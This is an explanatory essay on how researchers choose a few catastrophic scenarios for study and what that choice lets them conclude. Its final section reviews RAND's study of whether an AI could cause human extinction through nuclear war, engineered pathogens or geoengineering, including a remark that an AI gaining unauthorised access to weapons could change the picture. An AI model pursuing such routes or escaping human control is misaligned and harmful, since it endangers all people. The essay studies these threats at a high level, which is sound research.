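# How researchers choose a few catastrophic scenarios for close study, and what the choice does to their findings

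## Why researchers study only a few catastrophic scenarios, and how they choose them

A global catastrophe is an event that severely harms people across the world, with human extinction as the extreme case. Researchers draw the lower boundary in different places. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of methods that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) could borrow from other industries, gives several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order as examples. Few events of this size have happened, and nobody would survive an extinction to study it. Much of the research therefore uses scenarios, which are descriptions of how events could lead from a starting condition, such as a new virus or a false alarm at a missile-warning station, to an outcome.

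Listing scenarios takes much less work than studying them. In a common method described by Koessler and Schuett, researchers pick a few driving forces (key events or trends) and combine them in every consistent way. Two forces with two possible states each give up to four scenarios, and ten such forces give up to 1,024. A study's candidate list, which statisticians would call a sampling frame, is the larger set from which researchers pick. Its studied set is the few scenarios they examine in depth.

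Suppose that four researchers have one year and a list of sixty candidate scenarios. If they divide their 48 months of labour evenly, each scenario gets a little over three weeks, enough to summarise what other people have written about it. If it takes twelve months of labour to trace one scenario properly, including its physics, its death toll and the points at which somebody could intervene, the team can finish only four. Its coverage, the share of the candidates that it studies, is then one in fifteen. Coverage can also mean the share of the total risk that the studied scenarios account for. The four might account for most of the risk or hardly any of it, and the team usually cannot tell which before it has done the work. Social scientists face a similar trade-off. In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, Flyvbjerg (2006) writes that large samples have breadth but lack depth,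 while case studies have the opposite problem, and he thinks that a discipline needs both. The generality of a finding is how far it holds for scenarios that nobody studied, such as the other fifty-six in this example.

### Three ordinary reasons for a convenient choice

Research teams commonly choose their few scenarios because those scenarios fit the research question, because the team knows the subject, or because the report has limited space.

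The first reason to choose a scenario is that it fits the research question. A team that asks whether stored food would last people through a year without harvests has good reason to study a volcanic eruption that dims the sun rather than a power grid failure. Choosing by fit keeps the study relevant, but it tends to exclude scenarios whose relevance becomes clear only after someone studies them. A long grid failure, for example, might cause the same hunger by shutting down fertiliser plants. Fit can still be a principled reason because it refers to a property of the scenario, and an outsider can check it if the team writes down its rule.

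Koessler and Schuett wrote down their selection criteria, although they were choosing techniques for assessing risk rather than scenarios. They found more than 100 techniques and kept ten. A technique had to apply to harm to society as well as harm to the firm, and it had to handle improbable events with large effects. They also listed popular techniques they had left out, and said what would make them reconsider some of the exclusions. They criticized an earlier review for giving no criteria and for covering only the scenario that dominated the field at the time, in which one extremely capable AI escapes control and destroys humanity.

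Studies are more accurate when researchers choose scenarios within their expertise. Virologists will describe a pandemic better than an ice age, and a mistake in the basic science can ruin a study. Koessler and Schuett point out that scenario analysis offers no guidance on which driving forces to choose, so the result depends largely on what the participants know. They are most likely to leave out hazards that none of them has worked on, and hazards that span several disciplines without belonging to any one of them.

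Keeping a report short enough to hold readers' attention limits how many scenarios it can cover in detail. Sixty pages can cover four scenarios at fifteen pages each, or fifteen scenarios at four pages each. The limit on length makes researchers less likely to choose scenarios that take long to explain, such as those in which several modest shocks combine, and more likely to choose ones that readers already partly know.

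The researchers' expertise and the length of their publication carry no information about the scenarios. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, accept time, money, expertise and access as legitimate considerations, but say they give no methodological reason to prefer one case to another. They warn that choosing cases on these grounds can produce highly misleading results, and they ask researchers who do so to work out afterwards how their cases compare with the rest of the population. For the team above, that would mean asking what its four scenarios have in common that the other fifty-six lack.

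### Convenience, probability and purposive samples

A convenience sample is a set of cases that researchers choose because they know them, can easily reach them or have room for them. William & Mary's *Case Selection Module*, a teaching text, gives the example of someone who wants the opinions of a whole campus but hands out surveys only in three dormitories for first-year students. Such a sample risks selection bias, the error that arises when the reasons for choosing a case are connected with what the study measures. The three dormitories might be adequate for a survey of left-handedness, but they would be a poor sample for a survey of how well the university prepares people for work.

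In a probability sample, every candidate has a known, non-zero chance of selection, which lets a statistician calculate a margin of error. In a convenience sample those chances are unknown, so *Sample size determination*, a guide for health researchers, rules out statistical inference from such a sample to the larger population.

Choosing four scenarios at random would not solve the problem, however, because so small a sample can be unrepresentative. Seawright and Gerring had a computer draw random samples from a population in which a variable ran from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.5. It drew five hundred samples of a thousand cases each and five hundred samples of five cases each. The sample means averaged 0.499 for the large samples and 0.508 for the small ones, both close to the true mean. But their standard deviation was about 0.009 for the large samples and 0.128 for the small ones, which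 implies that roughly a third of the five-case samples missed the true mean by more than 0.128. A research team draws only one sample, so it cannot rely on errors averaging out over many draws.

Their answer is purposive selection, in which researchers choose cases by a stated rule because of what those cases can show. Some later evidence is more favorable to random selection. *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* compared nine methods by simulation, and the three that generally did best were simple random sampling and two purposive methods, influential and diverse selection. Seawright and Gerring also think a diverse sample probably has a better claim to representativeness than any other small sample. In another set of simulations, Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) found that selection rules differ strongly in how reliably they lead to valid causal conclusions, so having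 a rule doesn't guarantee a valid conclusion.

Random selection and purposive rules both require a list of cases, and catastrophe researchers also face the difficulty that nobody has a complete list of the ways a global catastrophe could happen. Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, observes that writers on case selection have tended to assume that researchers know the whole population of cases in advance, which is a big assumption even for protests or ethnic conflicts. Long lists of possible crises exist, and a careful one ends with an "all other" entry for what its compilers did not think of, but a team can draw at random only from the named entries.

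### Strategies from the social sciences

Seawright and Gerring describe seven purposive strategies, five of which are most relevant to scenario studies. Their running example is the relationship between national wealth and democracy in 1995, when almost all rich countries were democratic. The last column of the table uses an imaginary list of candidate catastrophes, with rough figures for warning time and deaths, in which deaths fall as the warning gets longer.

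| Strategy | What the researcher looks for | Example in Seawright and Gerring | Catastrophe scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | A case close to the general pattern | Any of 26 countries about as democratic as their wealth predicts | An influenza pandemic with some months of warning and a death toll near the trend |
| Diverse | Cases that span the full range | Three kinds of failed military deterrence, with cases of each | A war after a false alarm (minutes of warning), a pandemic (months) and slow warming (decades) |
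| Extreme | A case far from the average on one variable | Qatar and Saudi Arabia, at the bottom of the democracy scale | The engineered pathogen with the highest death toll on the list |
| Deviant | A case that the pattern explains badly | Cuba, Singapore and six others, less democratic than their wealth predicts | A crop disease that botanists spot ten years ahead and that still causes a worldwide famine |
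| Influential | A case on which the pattern itself depends | Nepal | An asteroid that astronomers track for a century before impact |

A typical case suits a researcher who wants to see how a known pattern works, here how months of warning lead to vaccines and empty trains. But the case is typical only relative to that pattern, so if the pattern is wrong, the case may be unusual in ways nobody has noticed. Diverse cases show the whole range but not how common each part of it is. For example, studying one scenario with minutes of warning and one with decades does not imply that the two are equally frequent.

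Researchers use extreme and deviant cases mainly for exploration. In the table's famine, which was foreseen for ten years, they would look for a missing factor, perhaps that no agency had the job of acting on the warning. If they find one, they then test it on the rest of the list. The asteroid has a different use. Because its warning time is so much longer than the others, the slope of the whole trend depends heavily on its death toll. If engineers deflect it, long warnings appear to save nearly everybody, and if they fail, the trend may vanish. Researchers study such a case to check whether the general pattern is reliable, and should not treat it as representative. The two strategies outside the table, most similar and most different, compare pairs of cases, such as two pandemics that are alike except that only one has a vaccine.

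Flyvbjerg adds the critical case, which a researcher chooses because a result there also holds for many other cases. In one of his examples, an occupational medicine clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents damage workers' brains. It studied a single workplace that met all the safety rules, rather than a sample of workplaces in its area. If damage appeared there, it was likely at less careful firms too. This was a "least likely" case, which is good for confirming a claim. To refute a claim, a researcher can use a "most likely" case. The sociologist John Goldthorpe and his colleagues chose Luton, an English industrial town, to test the thesis that prosperity was dissolving the working class. High wages made the thesis most likely to hold there, but the researchers still found a working-class culture.

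The same reasoning applies to scenarios. To test the claim that a volcanic winter would starve humanity to extinction, a researcher would take the most likely case for the claim, which is the largest plausible eruption, at the start of the northern growing season, with the granaries empty. If some people survive even that, some will survive smaller eruptions too. To support the claim that export bans turn a bad harvest into a famine, the researcher would take the least likely case, a mild eruption with full granaries and cooperative governments, and see whether famine follows anyway. One scenario can in this way support conclusions about many others, but only those that the researcher can rank as milder or harsher, so a result about eruptions does not extend to pandemics.

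The ranking can also be wrong. Flyvbjerg chose the Danish city of Aalborg for a study of planning and power because rational planning seemed stronger there than anywhere else in the country, so if power overrode planning in Aalborg, it would do so everywhere in Denmark. Halfway through, he discovered that the local Chamber of Industry and Commerce was also far stronger than its counterparts elsewhere, which made Aalborg an extreme case rather than a critical one. He had missed this because there was much less research on local power than on local planning. The risk of such a mistake is probably greater with scenarios, because researchers rank them using models of events that nobody has observed.

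### Choosing cases by their outcome

Political scientists have long warned against selecting cases "on the dependent variable", that is, by the outcome they want to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explains why. A researcher who wants to know why two countries grew fast needs to find out what they have in common and whether slow-growing countries lacked it. Studying only the two fast-growing countries can establish only what they have in common.

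Geddes's main example is the belief that repressing trade unions helps poor countries to grow. Scholars had found rapid growth and repressed unions in Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, and inferred that the repression helped cause the growth. Geddes scored labour repression on a four-point scale for a much wider set of developing countries and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and countries with more repression tended to grow slightly more slowly. She does not claim to have refuted the theory, which might still hold in a test that controlled for other factors.

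In her test, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation among the East Asian countries alone, the ones that regional specialists knew best. Growth in that region averaged 5.2 per cent a year, against 1.0 per cent in Africa, so a scholar who chose the region he knew had in effect chosen by outcome without meaning to.

Geddes also examined the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory, based mainly on France, Russia and China, that foreign military threats set off social revolutions. Geddes counted eight serious military defeats in Latin American countries with the social structure the theory requires. Only one, Bolivia's in 1935, was followed by a revolution within twenty years.

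Catastrophe research selects by outcome almost by definition, because a course of events becomes a candidate for study by ending in catastrophe. An outbreak that dies out in one village starts the same way as a pandemic scenario, and a false alarm that ends when an officer rechecks the instruments starts the same way as a nuclear war scenario, but neither becomes a candidate. If all four scenarios in a study feature a government that hides the first cases, researchers cannot conclude from them that secrecy causes pandemics, since governments may have been just as secretive about outbreaks that died out. The problem is in one respect worse than in political science, where the growth and revolutions being studied had at least happened. Scenario writers make up the ending, and they may include the secrecy because it makes that ending believable.

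How much harm this does depends on the question. Seawright and Gerring defend studying extreme cases as long as the researcher keeps the wider population in view and does not treat the extreme as representative. Geddes herself considers studies of this kind ideal for working out in detail how something happens and for finding possible causes, though they cannot test the resulting theories. Researchers can also use them to explain differences among the chosen cases, such as why one pandemic kills ten times as many people as another. A researcher who asks only whether a sequence of events could end in extinction needs no comparison group, because one sound example is enough to show that it could. To estimate how often it would, the researcher must also count the cases in which the sequence stops short of extinction.

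## What can be inferred from a few chosen scenarios

Suppose a team picks three scenarios by hand (a pandemic, a volcanic winter and a nuclear war) and works out how many people each would kill. The team could draw four kinds of conclusion: that at least one scenario can cause extinction (an existence claim), that no scenario can (an impossibility claim), that something is true of most scenarios, such as that they leave survivors (a frequency claim), or that the overall risk has a particular value, such as a 1 per cent chance of extinction this century (a total-risk claim).

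The claims differ in how much the team must know about the scenarios it did not study. An existence claim requires no knowledge of them. An impossibility claim requires knowing that they all fall short of extinction, a frequency claim requires knowing how many do, and a total-risk claim requires knowing their probabilities.

### Claims about what can and cannot happen

One sound example is enough to show that something can happen, however the researchers chose it. A pandemic scenario that a researcher chose because she wrote her thesis on influenza serves as well as one chosen at random. Flyvbjerg borrows an example from the philosopher Karl Popper, in which a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. In the same way, a scenario that shows something can happen refutes the claim that it is impossible.

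In Aalborg, Flyvbjerg found a counterexample to the model of free markets and competition that his university had taught him. Business leaders were making illicit deals with politicians and officials behind closed doors to keep competition out. Those deals had really happened, but scenario writers describe imagined events. To claim that a catastrophe can happen, they have to show that every step is possible and that the steps are possible together. For example, a virus may kill within hours or spread for weeks before its carriers feel ill, but it cannot do both in the same patient. Checking for such conflicts takes detailed work, and a team that studies only three scenarios has time for it.

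Impossibility claims are much harder to support. RAND, an American research organisation, started with a hypothesis of this kind in its study of three routes to human extinction. To prove such a claim by inspection, a team would have to examine every candidate. The alternative is to study a critical case. Flyvbjerg's example from physics is the school experiment in which a coin and a feather fall at the same speed in a tube without air. The two materials are so different that a result that holds for both probably holds for everything else.

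Bennett (2022) explains in *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies* that a critical case counts most against a theory when the theory and all its rivals predict the same outcome and that outcome does not occur. To test whether a pandemic could cause extinction, researchers would therefore assume open borders, no quarantine and no vaccine, much as they would assume empty granaries for a volcanic winter.

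The worst case can be hard to identify because scenarios vary in several ways at once. A pathogen that kills in a day may kill a larger share of the people it infects than one that kills in a month, but it has less time to spread. Catastrophes can also coincide, and evidence that people would survive a pandemic does not show that they would survive one during a worldwide crop failure. A critical case can support the claim that no pandemic on its own causes extinction, but not the much broader claim that nothing causes extinction.

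### How far an average can be off

Frequency claims are claims about averages. This is obvious for a statement such as "the scenarios score 6 out of 10 for severity", and it is also true of "most scenarios leave survivors", because a share is an average of ones and zeros. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact expression for the distance between the average of a sample and the average of the population it came from:

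sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

To apply it to scenarios, imagine the candidate list as a table with two columns. The first column holds each scenario's score. The second holds a 1 if the team studied the scenario and a 0 if it did not. The symbols then have these meanings:

- f is the number of studied scenarios divided by the number of candidates.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the scores over the whole list, which measures how much the scenarios differ. If they all had the same score, σ would be zero and a single scenario would give the right average.
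- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two columns, again over the whole list. It is positive if the team tended to pick scenarios with high scores, negative if it tended to pick low ones, and zero if its choice had no connection with the scores. Meng calls it the data defect correlation.

The sample mean equals the average of the product of the two columns, divided by f, the average of the second column. Subtracting the population mean leaves their covariance divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the second column, which contains only ones and zeros, has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f then gives the expression above.

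The identity holds however the team chose its scenarios, so *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of survey methods, states it for samples of every kind. But Meng requires that the recorded values be trustworthy. This is a large requirement for scenarios because their scores are themselves estimates, and any mistake in them is in addition to the error the formula describes.

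For a worked example, take an invented list of twenty scenarios, which somebody has scored for severity on a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2 points. The team studies three, so f is 0.15, and it leans somewhat towards severe scenarios, so that ρ is 0.3. The square root comes to 2.38, and 0.3 × 2.38 × 2 gives an error of about 1.4 points. If the whole list averages 5, the three will average about 6.4. They need not be extreme: scores of 6, 6 and 7 come close to producing this error. If the team studied twelve scenarios with the same ρ, the square root would fall to 0.82 and the error to about 0.5. (The ρ might not stay the same, of course. A team that has used up the scenarios it knows best may choose the others differently.)

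On a list of only twenty candidates, a correlation of 0.3 is close to what chance produces. Meng shows that under simple random sampling the average value of ρ² is 1/(N − 1), where N is the size of the population. For twenty candidates that is 1/19, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.23 in either direction. In survey data on the 2016 American presidential election, Meng found a much smaller ρ, about −0.005, for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump. But with more than 230 million eligible voters, that was enough to make an average over 2.3 million of them no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400. By the same calculation, the three scenarios above give an estimate about as accurate as two randomly chosen ones would, and the twelve about as accurate as nine. Selection bias therefore does much less damage on a list of twenty than in a national poll, at least in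 a single study. Over many studies, however, chance errors tend to cancel out, while a team that consistently prefers severe scenarios will overestimate every time.

No team can work out ρ from its studied set alone, because every scenario in that set has a 1 in the second column. Pollsters can calculate it once the votes are in, as *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) did state by state for the American election of 2024. Catastrophe researchers have no such check, so Meng suggests borrowing a plausible range for ρ from similar datasets and seeing how much the conclusions change across it. A cruder method would be to give all twenty candidates a rough score and compute ρ from those. The result would be no better than the scores, but it would reveal a strong lean towards severe scenarios if there were one.

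The identity also applies only to averages. Meng notes that nobody has yet worked out how to define an equivalent for a population's maximum or minimum, so a team can't use it to estimate how bad the worst unstudied scenario is.

### Small numbers mislead even without bias

Suppose that two of the twenty invented scenarios are dangerous, meaning that they could end in extinction, and that the team picks its three at random. There are 1,140 ways to choose three scenarios from twenty, and 816 of them include only the eighteen harmless ones. Even with a fair draw, the team therefore has a 72 per cent chance of missing both dangerous scenarios.

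A real team knows its results but not how many of the twenty scenarios on its list are dangerous, so it is more useful to work backwards from the results. Suppose all three chosen scenarios turn out harmless. If eleven of the twenty were dangerous, nine would be harmless, and 84 of the 1,140 possible choices of three would contain only harmless scenarios. That is about 7 per cent, so a statistician using the usual 5 per cent level could not reject the hypothesis that eleven are dangerous. With twelve dangerous scenarios, the figure drops to 56 in 1,140, just under 5 per cent, and the hypothesis could be rejected. Three harmless results are therefore compatible with a list on which most scenarios are dangerous.

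The table extends both calculations to larger studied sets from the same invented list.

| Scenarios studied, out of 20 | Error of the average if ρ = 0.3 (points) | Typical error of a random choice (points) | Chance that a random choice misses both dangerous scenarios | Largest number of dangerous scenarios compatible with finding none (5% level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 72% | 11 |
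| 6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 48% | 6 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 15% | 2 |
| 16 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3% | 1 |

Estimating an average takes far fewer scenarios than ruling out a rare danger. Twelve scenarios are enough to estimate the average to within about half a point, but even if sixteen prove harmless, one of the remaining four could still be dangerous.

The last two columns assume that the scenarios were drawn at random, and a hand-picked set may give stronger or weaker evidence. If the team chose the three scenarios that looked most dangerous, and is good at judging danger, three harmless results are stronger evidence than the table indicates. If it chose the three it knew best, this kind of calculation doesn't apply.

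### Why the studied routes give only a lower bound on total risk

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and the damage it would do. To find the probability of at least a million deaths, an analyst adds up the probabilities of all the scenarios with a million deaths or more. The sum is correct only if no event falls under two scenarios, so Kaplan and Garrick want the scenarios to be mutually exclusive. The list must also be complete, because an analyst who leaves out an extinction scenario will underestimate the probability of at least a million deaths, of at least a billion deaths and of extinction.

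A team that adds up only its own three scenarios therefore gets a lower bound. Every future in which one of the three routes leads to extinction is a future in which some route does, so the second probability cannot be smaller than the first:

P(route A, B or C) ≤ P(any route)

If the team puts the chance of extinction this century at 1 per cent for nuclear war, 0.5 per cent for a pandemic and 0.2 per cent for a volcanic winter, and no future is counted under more than one scenario, the total chance of extinction is at least 1.7 per cent. If the scenarios can overlap, adding the figures may overstate the total. For example, if three independent events have probabilities of 40, 30 and 20 per cent, the sum is 90 per cent, but the chance that at least one happens is about 66 per cent. Whether or not the scenarios overlap, the total is at least as high as the largest single figure.

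A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptably low. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2019), in *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, call a set of scenarios comprehensive when the remaining uncertainty is small enough to settle whether the system is safe. Suppose the limit is one chance in a thousand. If three scenarios already add up to two in a thousand, the system is unsafe, whatever the other seventeen add. If the three add up to only a fifth of the limit, the team still needs an upper bound on the risk from everything it left out, which the three scenarios do not provide.

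The bound can also fail if an analyst overestimates the probability of a route, because the supposed minimum may then exceed the true total. A subtler problem is that a probability usually applies to a category of events, while a study describes one example. Kaplan and Garrick point out that a scenario called "pipe break" includes breaks of many kinds and sizes. Similarly, a team may trace one pandemic, with a specific virus and first city, and then apply its 0.5 per cent estimate to pandemics in general. The exact story has a probability close to zero. To estimate a probability for the category, the team has to make a claim about frequency, namely that enough other pandemics would end the same way.

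Kaplan and Garrick also discuss a critic of an American reactor safety study, who objected that the true list of scenarios is infinite and that he would never trust a finite one. They think the objection has merit but applies equally to every alternative to reactors. They propose adding a residual category to the list for "all other" scenarios. They estimate its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, using the evidence that nothing in the category has happened yet.

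The strength of this evidence depends on how rare the events are. If unlisted catastrophes struck once every ten years on average, the chance of 75 years without one would be about one in 1,800. If they struck once every thousand years, that chance would be 93 per cent. The record therefore nearly rules out the first rate but is only weak evidence against the second. For rare catastrophes, analysts base their figure for the residual category mostly on what they believed beforehand.

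### Do scenarios have a population?

The best defence of a hand-picked set is that scenarios, unlike the voters in an electorate, are not a fixed population, although all this arithmetic treats them as one. Scenarios exist because somebody wrote them down. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, observe that different methods of identifying scenarios can produce different sets for the same problem. The list also changes with time, and one from 1900 would not have included nuclear war. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, notes that a risk analysis has to rely on the knowledge available when somebody undertakes it, which is only part of what would ever prove relevant.

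The objection applies even to a complete list, because it could be divided up in many ways. In the invented list, 2 of the 20 scenarios were dangerous, or 10 per cent. Suppose that one of the two is a nuclear war, and that a second team splits it into eleven versions according to who fires first and at what. The list now has 30 entries, 12 of them dangerous, or 40 per cent, although nothing in the world has changed. The split also changes f, and may change ρ and σ.

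This is a sound objection to using Meng's identity to measure error in scenario studies, since the "population mean" depends on how someone divided the possibilities into scenarios. But it is at least as strong an objection to claims about frequency. If there is no population, "most scenarios" has no definite meaning, so a team that uses the objection to dismiss the sampling problem cannot then report what most scenarios are like.

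Claims about total risk depend less on how finely the team divides its scenarios. If nuclear war has a probability of 0.6 per cent, the probabilities of its eleven versions add up to 0.6 per cent, and dividing them further doesn't change that total. A studied set's share of the total risk is therefore a more meaningful measure of coverage than its share of the entries on a list.

### Generalising through a mechanism

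*Re-conceptualizing Generalization* (Gobo, 2008) reports that statistically trained methodologists doubt generalisations from case studies because the cases are few and because researchers choose them without regard to sampling theory. The second part of the defence responds to both doubts. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, quotes the methodologist Robert Yin, who holds that case studies, like experiments, generalise to theoretical propositions and not to populations. In what he calls analytic generalisation, researchers first show how their findings bear on a theory, or on a theoretical sequence of events, and then apply the theory to other situations in which similar events might occur. Yin's example is Allison and Zelikow's book on the Cuban missile crisis, in which they extended the lessons of the crisis to other confrontations between superpowers.

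Bennett describes Emily Whitehead, a young leukaemia patient who in 2012 received an experimental treatment with altered immune cells. Within days she was close to death. Her doctors discovered that one inflammatory substance in her blood had reached a thousand times its normal level. They gave her a drug that blocks it, and she recovered quickly. Her doctors learned from her case what was endangering patients like her and how they might stop it, although a single case is almost no evidence of how often the treatment works.

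Scenario studies can use the same reasoning. A team that traces a volcanic winter finds that dimmer sunlight shortens the growing season and that harvests fail on several continents at once. The finding should also hold for an asteroid impact that fills the upper atmosphere with dust, because the loss of sunlight causes the harvest failures, whatever dims the sun. The team can say this without counting scenarios, but it has to say where the mechanism stops applying. *Inductive, analogical, and communicative generalization*, which discusses Yin's account, adds that the unstudied cases must fall within the theory's scope. A pandemic falls outside it because it does not dim sunlight.

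Some researchers think populations still matter to the argument. Gerring (2004), in *What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good for?*, defines a case study as an intensive study of one unit that aims to generalise across a larger set of units. Bennett's account lies between Gerring's and Yin's. In one of Bennett's examples, a researcher asks a voter why she backed an unlikely candidate and learns that the candidate is her sister-in-law. The explanation is convincing, but it will apply to very few other voters. Darwin's theory of natural selection also began with a few species, but it applies to all living things. It applies more widely because its enabling conditions are found wherever there are living things, while few voters in a large electorate are close relatives of a candidate.

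Researchers therefore still need to consider a population, but one of conditions rather than scenarios. Conditions are often easier to count. Nobody can list every way a worldwide famine might begin, but researchers can list the world's countries and find out how many store enough grain for a year.

A more serious weakness is that a scenario cannot surprise its writers as a real case can. Bennett recounts that during the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, reported cases fell because frightened communities had chased health workers away and sick people were avoiding the clinics. International experts missed this explanation until events contradicted them. Flyvbjerg maintains that researchers who do intensive case studies typically report being corrected in this way. Scenario writers, however, supply the mechanism themselves. If export bans make a famine worse in their scenario, that is because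 they assumed it, and the evidence for this effect has to come from real harvest failures or a well-tested model. Unless the team brings in that evidence, Yin's first step is missing.

Invented cases can refute a belief by logic alone. Flyvbjerg attributes to Aristotle the view that heavier objects fall faster, and retells Galileo's argument against it. Two equal weights fall side by side. If they are tied together, they form one object of double the weight, which on Aristotle's view should now fall faster, although the tying is the only change. A single scenario can expose a contradiction in much the same way. If every government plans to import grain when its harvest fails, one scenario in which all harvests fail in the same year shows that the plans cannot all work.

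Conclusions that use words such as "usually", "main" or "unlikely" treat a few chosen scenarios as a representative sample. If a secretive government delays the response in all three of a team's scenarios, the team can explain how secrecy can cause delay, but it cannot conclude that secrecy is the main cause. Under Yin's replication logic, researchers also look for cases in which they expect a different result. A fourth scenario, with an open government, would serve that purpose if the team estimated the delay from evidence about real bureaucracies instead of assuming a fast response. If the response were equally slow, the team could no longer attribute the delay to secrecy.

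## RAND's study of three routes to human extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon asked whether an AI could kill every human being. They examined three ways it might try: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate overheating of the planet. They began with the claim that no AI could succeed, which three cases could refute but could hardly confirm.

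Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, described it for general readers in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. He and his colleagues started out sceptical that AI could end humanity. They also doubted that forecasts of the risk were much use to policymakers. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent. The researchers therefore tried to describe in detail how AI could cause extinction.

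The RAND researchers hypothesised that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to wipe out with any tool it might have. They counted only the death of everyone as extinction, which excluded a collapse of civilisation that left survivors. They also set aside whether an AI would try to kill people and asked only whether it could succeed.

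This standard is strict, because a route could kill almost everyone without disproving the hypothesis. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

### Why the team chose these three

The one reason Vermeer gives in his article for choosing these threats is that people commonly perceive all three as existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or to its whole future. This is a rule of sorts, because an outsider can check a threat's reputation. But reputation depends on what people believe about a threat and only indirectly on what it could do. To test a claim that something is impossible, researchers need critical cases, which here are the routes most likely to end in extinction. A threat's reputation is at best a rough guide to those.

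The study's focus on extinction explains some of the omissions. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a panel discussion, three of Vermeer's colleagues named the AI risks that worried them most. Benjamin Boudreaux described small but worsening harms to institutions. Jonathan Welburn feared a collapse of the whole system, with wealth and decisions in the hands of a few owners of technology, though he expected people to come through it eventually. Jeff Alstott feared that somebody would bring back smallpox. Only Alstott's worry falls within a route that Vermeer's team studied. The other two would leave most people alive, so the team had a principled reason to leave them out.

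Familiarity probably also influenced the choice of routes. All three have counterparts among the six hazards that RAND (2024) had assessed for the American government. The other hazards were AI itself and two that an AI could hardly cause, supervolcanoes and asteroid and comet impacts. The set of routes is therefore somewhere between a purposive selection and a convenience sample. The team had reasons for including each route, but those reasons do not show that the three are the most dangerous.

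Within each route, the team searched more systematically. For nuclear war, Vermeer takes an extreme scenario in which an AI can launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. For climate change, he first considers ordinary warming that an AI speeds up, judges it insufficient to cause extinction, and then considers a much worse scenario. If an extreme scenario leaves survivors, that can be evidence that milder scenarios of the same kind would too, but not that other kinds would.

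### The three verdicts

The study reached a different conclusion about each of the three routes, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them.

| Route | The team's conclusion | Effect on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for an AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction | Consistent with it |
| Pathogens | Unable to determine whether extinction is likely, and unable to rule it out | Undecided |
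| Malicious geoengineering | A true extinction threat, but with an unclear part for AI | A potential refutation |

The study's conclusion about nuclear weapons rests on two obstacles, one institutional and one physical. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the team concluded that AI could not "at present" cause nuclear weapons to be used, because command systems have strict safeguards. It added that this could change if governments included AI in the chain of decision, or if an AI gained unauthorised access. Even if an AI could launch every nuclear weapon, Vermeer argues, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors.

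The physical obstacle supports the hypothesis more than the safeguards do, because it would remain if they failed. But it depends on the size of the world's arsenals. Dr. Geist, another RAND researcher, said at a panel covered by the news site The Debrief that today's weapons probably could not cause human extinction, but that a country could apparently build an arsenal that plausibly would.

Other experts rate the danger higher. A commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* examined 17 global threats to health and said that only two of them, nuclear conflict and the misuse of AI, had "extinction potential", as Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports. The commission emphasised famine, which would reach regions far from the fighting. The two positions may be close. Vermeer writes that a nuclear war would "probably" not kill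 everybody, which leaves some chance that it would, and an editorial that *The Lancet* published with the commission's analysis calls the likelihood low. Vermeer's claim is still weaker than the hypothesis, which asserts that extinction is impossible.

In his article, Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but the study's conclusion, shown in the table, is more reserved. In both, the main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to find another way to reach them.

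The third route is to release greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide until nowhere on Earth is habitable. The authors concluded that this could end humanity, but they could not say how an AI might be instrumental in it.

In this study, a threat's reputation was a poor guide to its danger. The team found no plausible way for nuclear war, perhaps the most familiar of the three threats, to cause extinction. It found its clearest threat only by looking beyond ordinary climate change to a variant that few people would have named. Three cases are too few to measure how well reputation predicts danger, but this result gives some reason to suspect that unfamiliar threats the team did not study may also be dangerous.

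### What would have confirmed the hypothesis, and what could refute it

Studying a few hand-picked scenarios was a reasonable way to try to refute the hypothesis, since one route that clearly could cause extinction would have been enough. It was a poor way to support the hypothesis, because even if all three routes had clearly fallen short, a fourth might have succeeded. Vermeer seems to have seen the project as an attempt at refutation, since he writes that proving the hypothesis wrong would mean that AI might pose a real extinction risk.

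Whether the team refuted the hypothesis depends on how one reads it. The geoengineering scenario contains an extinction threat, but the hypothesis is about AI, and the AI's part in this scenario is unclear. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because an undecided verdict, such as the one on pathogens, does not count as a refutation. If the team had started from the opposite claim, that an AI could cause extinction with pathogens, the same verdict would not have refuted that claim either, so when the evidence is inconclusive, researchers are left with whichever claim they started from.

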